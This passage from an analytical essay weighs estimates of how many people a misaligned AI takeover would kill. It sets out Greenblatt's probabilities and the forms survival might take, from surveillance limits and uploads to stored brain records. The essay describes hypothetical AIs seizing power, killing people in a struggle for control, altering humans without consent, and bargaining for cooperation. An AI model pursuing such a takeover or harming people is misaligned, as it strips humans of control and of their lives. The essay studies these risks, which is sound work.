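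| 35 per cent | Greenblatt's later figure for kindness alone | 68 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 15 per cent | The sceptical reader's higher figure | 86 per cent | 91 per cent |
| 10 per cent | The sceptical reader's lower figure | 91 per cent | 94 per cent |

Replacing 85 per cent with 10 to 15 per cent therefore raises the chance of extinction from about one in four or five to about nine in ten. Replacing it with 2 per cent raises the chance of extinction to 98 per cent, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, so someone could agree with them while accepting every other number in Greenblatt's notes.

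The rule may slightly overstate the change. If a tenth of the AIs with no motive to save people didn't grow quickly and left some people alive, the sceptical reader's figures would give a 79 to 83 per cent chance of extinction. Keeping Greenblatt's ratio, in which 15 of every 25 industrial disasters leave nobody alive, would give only 52 to 54 per cent. But that ratio comes from a world in which most AIs have some motive to save people. Applying it here would mean that many indifferent AIs left survivors for no reason, which contradicts his premise.

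The other inputs matter much less, at least over the range that people have argued for. Doubling the chance of extinction from active motives, from 4 to 8 per cent, raises the total from 22 to 26 per cent. Doubling the figure for the struggle for power raises the total to 27 per cent. If everyone died whenever a slight motive wasn't enough, instead of some people surviving, the total would be 34 per cent.

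Greenblatt later split the 85 per cent into parts. He gave about a 35 per cent chance that an AI would care enough by itself to give up more than a ten-billionth of its resources, and about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it an incentive to do so. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

That is almost exactly his original figure, but the 75 per cent applies only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other treatment of humans. If there were an even chance that both conditions held, the chance of a motive would fall to 59 per cent and the chance of extinction would rise to 46 per cent.

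The LessWrong reader whose figures give the 62.5 per cent row particularly doubts the second condition, because scans might attract more bidders than living people would. That reader allows at most 50 per cent for trade and 25 per cent for kindness, but thinks both chances are much lower. Greenblatt also agrees that his two parts aren't independent. If people, on reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less kindness from AIs and fewer offers from outsiders. At worst, if AIs were kind only when trade would have protected people anyway, the combined chance would be no higher than 75 per cent.

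### How much evidence the inputs have

A patient AI would give up little by sparing people. This follows from Ord's cosmology and is the best-supported part of the estimate. It supports the claim that a slight motive to spare people could be enough, but it is not evidence that an AI would have one. The estimated chance that impatience, a race or neglect would defeat a slight motive rests on judgement about how minds and institutions behave, and nobody has data on AIs that run an economy.

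There is some evidence about kindness, but it points both ways. People are somewhat kind to weaker creatures. In a game, present models spared animals when the instructions mentioned morality but mostly ran them over otherwise. Neither observation is precise enough to distinguish a 35 per cent chance of kindness from a 10 per cent chance. No observations support payment by outsiders, which contributes more than kindness to the 85 per cent figure. Anyone who gives payment no weight but accepts Greenblatt's later figure for kindness should expect extinction in about two out of three takeovers.

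History offers a little evidence about how many people would die in the struggle for power. Greenblatt says he was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. His critics answer that coup leaders need people to rule, whereas AIs wouldn't. Another reader thought an AI might start a nuclear war as the quickest way to win, because machines would survive it better than humans. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Past coups and studies of nuclear war can suggest how deadly a method would be, but not which method an AI would choose, and the average of 25 per cent depends on that choice.

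The figures for AIs that actively want to harm people are based only on judgement. Greenblatt reasons that an AI might acquire odd preferences about humans because humans feature so heavily in its training. He gives this possibility less weight because he expects an AI that reflected on its values to settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. He puts the chance of many deaths from this cause at 8 per cent, but his reasoning is equally consistent with 2 or 20 per cent.

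Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". When LessWrong's editors featured them, he said he would have preferred a better post on the subject, but he didn't think one existed yet. One reader had no idea how seriously to take the percentages in posts like this, and suspected that nobody knew enough to give a number. That complaint is fair for the totals, because the most important input is also one of the least certain.

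## What kinds of survival are possible and whether they matter

If a misaligned AI took over and spared people, their situation could range from keeping Earth and most of their present freedoms to existing only as data that the AI never used. People who agree about what would happen can still disagree about whether it counts as survival and whether it is much better than extinction.

### Earth under limits

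In the mildest outcome, the AI leaves people on Earth and stops them only from threatening it. *Quick polls on AGI doom* describes two versions of this. In both, the AI takes control without bloodshed, prevents people from building rival AIs or settling space, and lets human welfare rise rapidly. In one version it enforces its limits through a surveillance state, and in the other it interferes as little as it can. Soares and Greenblatt would both call this survival, though Soares thinks it unlikely.

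Commenters on the July 2025 LessWrong post *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* disagreed about what life under permanent disempowerment would be like. One associated it with nightmares like *The Matrix*, or at best with the overzealous robot caretakers of *WALL-E*. Another thought an AI that spared people would have no reason to make them miserable. This commenter reasoned that the AI would gain almost nothing by withholding medicine or self-government, but would give up nearly everything it wanted by letting people have the reachable universe.

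The second commenter is probably right about medicine. But some restrictions would be useful to the AI, especially on chips and rockets. How much they intruded on daily life would depend on what people needed to build a dangerous rival. If they needed a large factory, the AI could watch only factories, but if a laptop were enough, it might have to watch every home.

People might also keep the whole Solar System. That could make them extremely rich, but they would still have only one of all the stars within reach.

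### A small protected population

An AI might keep far fewer people. The poll includes a future in which about 1,000 humans live on a space station forever. In another, the AI saves about 1,000 people in a bunker while its industry overheats Earth, and their descendants eventually repopulate the planet. In either case, a person alive today would have about a one-in-eight-million chance of being saved.

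Greenblatt would count both as survival for the species, but by the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold of 5,000 people, both would have counted as extinction, even though the population in the bunker recovers.

Some people might find comfort in the survival of a few humans. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people preferred a small humanity that lasts a long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to one that ends sooner. They take this as evidence that people value humanity's continuation for its own sake, not only because future people would be happy.

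A critic of the poll objected that such outcomes aren't stable, because people who are powerless, worthless and an obstacle to those in power just end up dead. That seems too quick, since 1,000 people on a space station would hardly be an obstacle. The greater danger is that the AI might change its mind. If it has a chance q of doing so each year, the chance that it still protects the population after t years is:

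(1 − q)^t

If q, the chance that the population dies out in any given year, is 0.1 per cent, the population has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. An AI could avoid this by permanently fixing its own goals, but the people on the station could not check whether it had.

### Altered people

An AI could also keep people alive but change them, for instance so that they approved of the AI. The changed people might be content and say so sincerely. But under the definition in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, they would still count as dead if the changes were drastic and they hadn't given informed consent.

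Changing humanity need not be a loss in itself. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that it might be very desirable for our descendants to become a different species, and that permanently ruling this out could be a catastrophe. So the main objection to an AI altering people would be that the AI chose the changes.

Consent is harder to use as a test for later generations. An AI could let everyone now alive grow old unaltered and change only the children born afterwards, who would have no earlier preferences for it to violate. Soares would probably call the result a facsimile of humanity, even if nobody had died early.

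### Uploads

An uploaded person could live in a simulated world as pleasant as the AI chose to make it. But they would be even more vulnerable to the AI than a person with a body, because it could pause, copy or edit them at any time.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could survive as an upload. On the psychological view, a person survives as long as their memories, character and plans continue in the right way, so a good enough upload could be the same person. On the biological view, a person is a living organism, so an upload would not be the same person even if it had all their memories. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that uploading is death, and about 27 per cent towards the view that it is survival.

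One argument that people would not survive being uploaded starts with a scan that leaves the original person unharmed. That person and the upload would then have separate experiences, so they would seem to be two people. If the AI shot the original an hour later, the upload would be little comfort to that person. It is hard to see why the original would fare any better if the scan itself destroyed their brain.

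Defenders of uploading often reply with a gradual version. If tiny machines replaced a person's neurons one at a time over several years, and the person went on thinking and behaving as before, there would be no obvious moment of death. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that identity isn't what matters, so having a successor with your memories and character could be about as good as ordinary survival, even if the successor wasn't strictly you.

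Asking uploads whether they had survived wouldn't settle the question, because an accurate copy would remember being the original and say it had survived, whether or not it was right. Its answer also wouldn't prove that it was conscious. Bostrom describes a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological minds, leaving a society that could be very wealthy but have nobody to enjoy the wealth.

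Greenblatt avoids most of this by asking whether the person agrees to the upload or would be fine with it on reflection. So if the AI scanned two people in the same way, one could count as alive and the other as dead. This is a sensible way to respect what people want, but it doesn't help if someone consents because they wrongly believe their upload will be conscious.

### Stored records

Yudkowsky and Soares consider even more limited forms of survival in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI might preserve human brains, or keep a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run emulations of humans in a controlled setting. They don't think this would be a great outcome, and they expect such endings to be mostly unhappy.

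Someone in storage would experience nothing. If the AI ran the record 1,000 years later, the resulting mind might feel that no time had passed, as after an anaesthetic. A defender of the psychological view could then say the person had survived. If nobody ever ran the record, Greenblatt would count the person as dead. So while the record was in storage, nobody could say whether the person was permanently dead, because that would depend on what the AI or its customers did later.

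Freezing people is less extreme, since they would get their own bodies back. In one of the poll's options, the AI freezes humans before its industry overheats Earth and revives them once the planet has recovered. But the organiser guessed that nearly everyone would call this doom.

### Why survival might still be a catastrophe

Many writers on AI risk call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to permanently destroy most of its potential for desirable development. His four classes of existential risk are extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically advanced future that is dismally flawed beyond repair, and a good start that later goes to ruin. He thinks almost everyone would agree that a lasting future in which a few people lived miserably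 in a wrecked ecosystem, while great technology went unused, would be a catastrophe.

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes the shorter definition that Ord uses, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says we could lose that potential through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form.

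Bostrom's reasoning depends on how many people could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10^18 years of human life on this planet. An AI that left Earth alone could allow all of that. But Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans spread across the reachable universe is 10^34 years of life, which is 10^16 times as much. If a year of life counts equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, confining people to Earth destroys nearly all the value their future could have had.

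An individual can also lose almost everything without dying. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom counts a life sentence as a "terminal" harm to a person, along with death and permanent severe brain damage. His example for a larger group is permanent enslavement. These examples fit the surveillance state better than the light-touch version, in which ordinary people might be freer and healthier than many are now.

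The definitions don't make every AI takeover a catastrophe. By "humanity", Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AIs. Greaves (2023) argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the replacement of humans by AIs need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the AIs had a similar capacity for intelligence and wellbeing. Even AIs without feelings might create large numbers of happy beings. Disempowerment is therefore a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense only if the AIs would do little of value with what they had taken. Greenblatt expects a takeover to make the future much less good.

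One commenter on the July 2025 post suggested that if an AI left humans the Solar System, that would be evidence of decent values, and that such an AI would probably do broadly good things elsewhere too. But this is weak evidence if the AI spared people only because someone gave it something in return.

Permanence is another difficulty because, as Greaves points out, someone judging a global takeover soon after it happened couldn't be certain it would last. She prefers a definition based on how much value we should expect to lose, which would let people call a takeover an existential catastrophe without waiting thousands of years to see whether it ended.

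### What most people care about

Critics find it absurd to put the loss of distant galaxies in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. In the discussion of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, one argued that people compare the future with what they have now, so they are terrified of losing their lives but only disappointed to miss an improvement. The commenter noted that a war is "existential" for a country if it threatens to destroy the country, not if it limits future growth.

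Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but she thinks the broader idea would still need a name. She also acknowledges that some moral theories put less weight on lost future generations. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and it isn't obvious that never existing is bad for anyone.

The two ways of counting can give very different probabilities. According to the July 2025 post, someone could put the chance of "doom" at 20 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 90 to 98 per cent if they expected most takeovers to leave people alive but with very little of the universe.

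Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how ordinary people weigh extinction against a disaster that leaves survivors. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people, and one that killed everybody. Participants counted as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought going from 80 to 100 per cent killed was worse than going from none to 80 per cent. The table gives the share who did, among those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

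| Version of the question | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23 per cent | 19 per cent |
| The catastrophe leaves people unable to have children instead of killing them | 47 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Participants read about the long-term consequences | 50 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a very long and far better future | 77 per cent | 67 per cent |

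Without prompting, most people focused on the immediate deaths, as the critics say. But many more thought extinction was uniquely bad once they considered what might come after. This gives some support to Soares, who doubts that most people care mainly about themselves and their loved ones and guesses that they would change their minds on reflection.

The comparison with disempowerment is indirect because the survivors in Schubert and colleagues' question could rebuild and regain a good future, while survivors of an AI takeover might not be able to. If people value preventing extinction largely for the future it protects, as the last row suggests, they might also care a good deal about losing that future in some other way.

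*Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, gives less reason to expect arguments to change people's priorities. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but people thought the chance would have to be about 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be society's highest priority. Giving them reasons to rank prevention higher made little difference.

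### Telling people that everyone will die

Most people think first about the deaths, so it matters what they are told about them. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a critic told Soares that if some people would probably survive, saying that AI will almost certainly kill everyone is "deceptive rhetoric". The critic said it could frighten people who don't care much about distant galaxies into working for a cause that is mostly about galaxies, and compared it with a climate activist falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill all of humanity. Soares cares more about the long-term future than about whether a few people survive, so the critic thought he should be especially careful to check a claim that suited his purpose.

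Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He accepted that "exotic afterlives", such as aliens restoring people from stored records or someone rescuing them in a simulation, were plausible, but he saw no need to mention them in a warning. He pointed out that most people profess belief in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end.

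This is a good answer for stored records. If an AI burned everyone's bodies and aliens later ran copies, "everyone died" would be a normal way to describe what happened on Earth. But it doesn't answer the critic's main example, in which an AI uses a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive in their own bodies. Soares's reply to that example relies on his belief that such an outcome is improbable. His warning is honest if he believes it, but someone who accepted Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction couldn't honestly repeat it.

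The supplement is a little more cautious than the book's title. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they expect superintelligence to kill us, "but only mostly". A warning that gave only the chance of extinction could falsely reassure people who assumed that life would go on as normal if humanity survived. A more informative warning would give separate chances for loss of control, mass death and extinction.

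### Decisions that depend on the answer

Greenblatt thinks people should probably act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, and whether they put the chance of extinction at 10 or 90 per cent.

He is clearly right about someone who cares mostly about the long-term future. Suppose a takeover destroys 95 per cent of the future's value even if people survive, and extinction destroys all of it. Increasing the chance of extinction from 10 to 90 per cent then raises the expected loss only from 95.5 to 99.5 per cent. He is also right that either death toll is reason enough to try to prevent a takeover.

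The disagreement matters more to someone who cares only about whether people live and is deciding how much risk to accept. If they would accept a 5 per cent chance of dying in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI, they could tolerate a 20 per cent chance of a takeover that killed a quarter of people, but only about a 5.6 per cent chance of one that killed 90 per cent.

One respondent to the forum poll reasoned this way. They considered it acceptable to develop artificial general intelligence even with an 80 per cent chance of doom, partly because they expected most of that doom to be fairly mild disempowerment, in which the AI might still help to end poverty and ageing. The median highest acceptable chance of doom was 1 per cent, though only five to seven people answered. A critic replied that nobody has the right to gamble with a million or a billion lives, whatever the benefits.

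The expected death toll could also change which safety measures people choose, since some might reduce deaths without preventing a takeover. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a takeover that kills half of humanity, lowering that chance by one percentage point saves 40 million lives on average. Lowering the death toll from 50 to 40 per cent of humanity saves 160 million on average, but does nothing to keep humans in control. That reduction wouldn't save many lives if the AI's industry would kill everyone later anyway.

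People facing an AI that was already winning would have to decide whether to fight. Let a be the share of people who would survive if they gave in, and b the share who would survive if they fought and lost. If everyone would survive a victory, fighting saves more lives on average only if the chance of winning is above:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

If 80 per cent of people would survive surrender and 50 per cent would survive defeat, they should fight only with a better than 60 per cent chance of winning. If only 5 per cent would survive surrender and nobody would survive defeat, a chance above 5 per cent is enough to justify fighting. Those who believe that a takeover means certain death therefore have good reason to resist in situations where others should negotiate.

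A similar problem arises in deciding how much to offer an AI for its reliable cooperation. Suppose the AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and a takeover would destroy 95 per cent of the future's value. Someone who values every part of the future equally should offer at most 9.5 per cent of it. Someone who mainly wants people to survive could offer far more, because even one star's resources would be plenty for everyone alive. But if they expected a takeover to spare nearly everybody, they would have much less reason to make such an offer.

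Developers might also have to choose between kinds of failure. For example, impatient AIs might attempt fewer takeovers than patient ones but have less reason to spare people. Suppose patient AIs had a 20 per cent chance of taking over and would then kill 30 per cent of people, while impatient ones had a 10 per cent chance and would kill 80 per cent. Patient AIs would kill an average of 6 per cent of people rather than 8 per cent, but would be twice as likely to take control.

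Reducing deaths could make things worse for the survivors. Greenblatt warns that a takeover could leave people alive in conditions as bad as death or worse. An AI that cared intensely about humans in some distorted way might be more likely than an indifferent one both to keep them alive and to subject them to such conditions.
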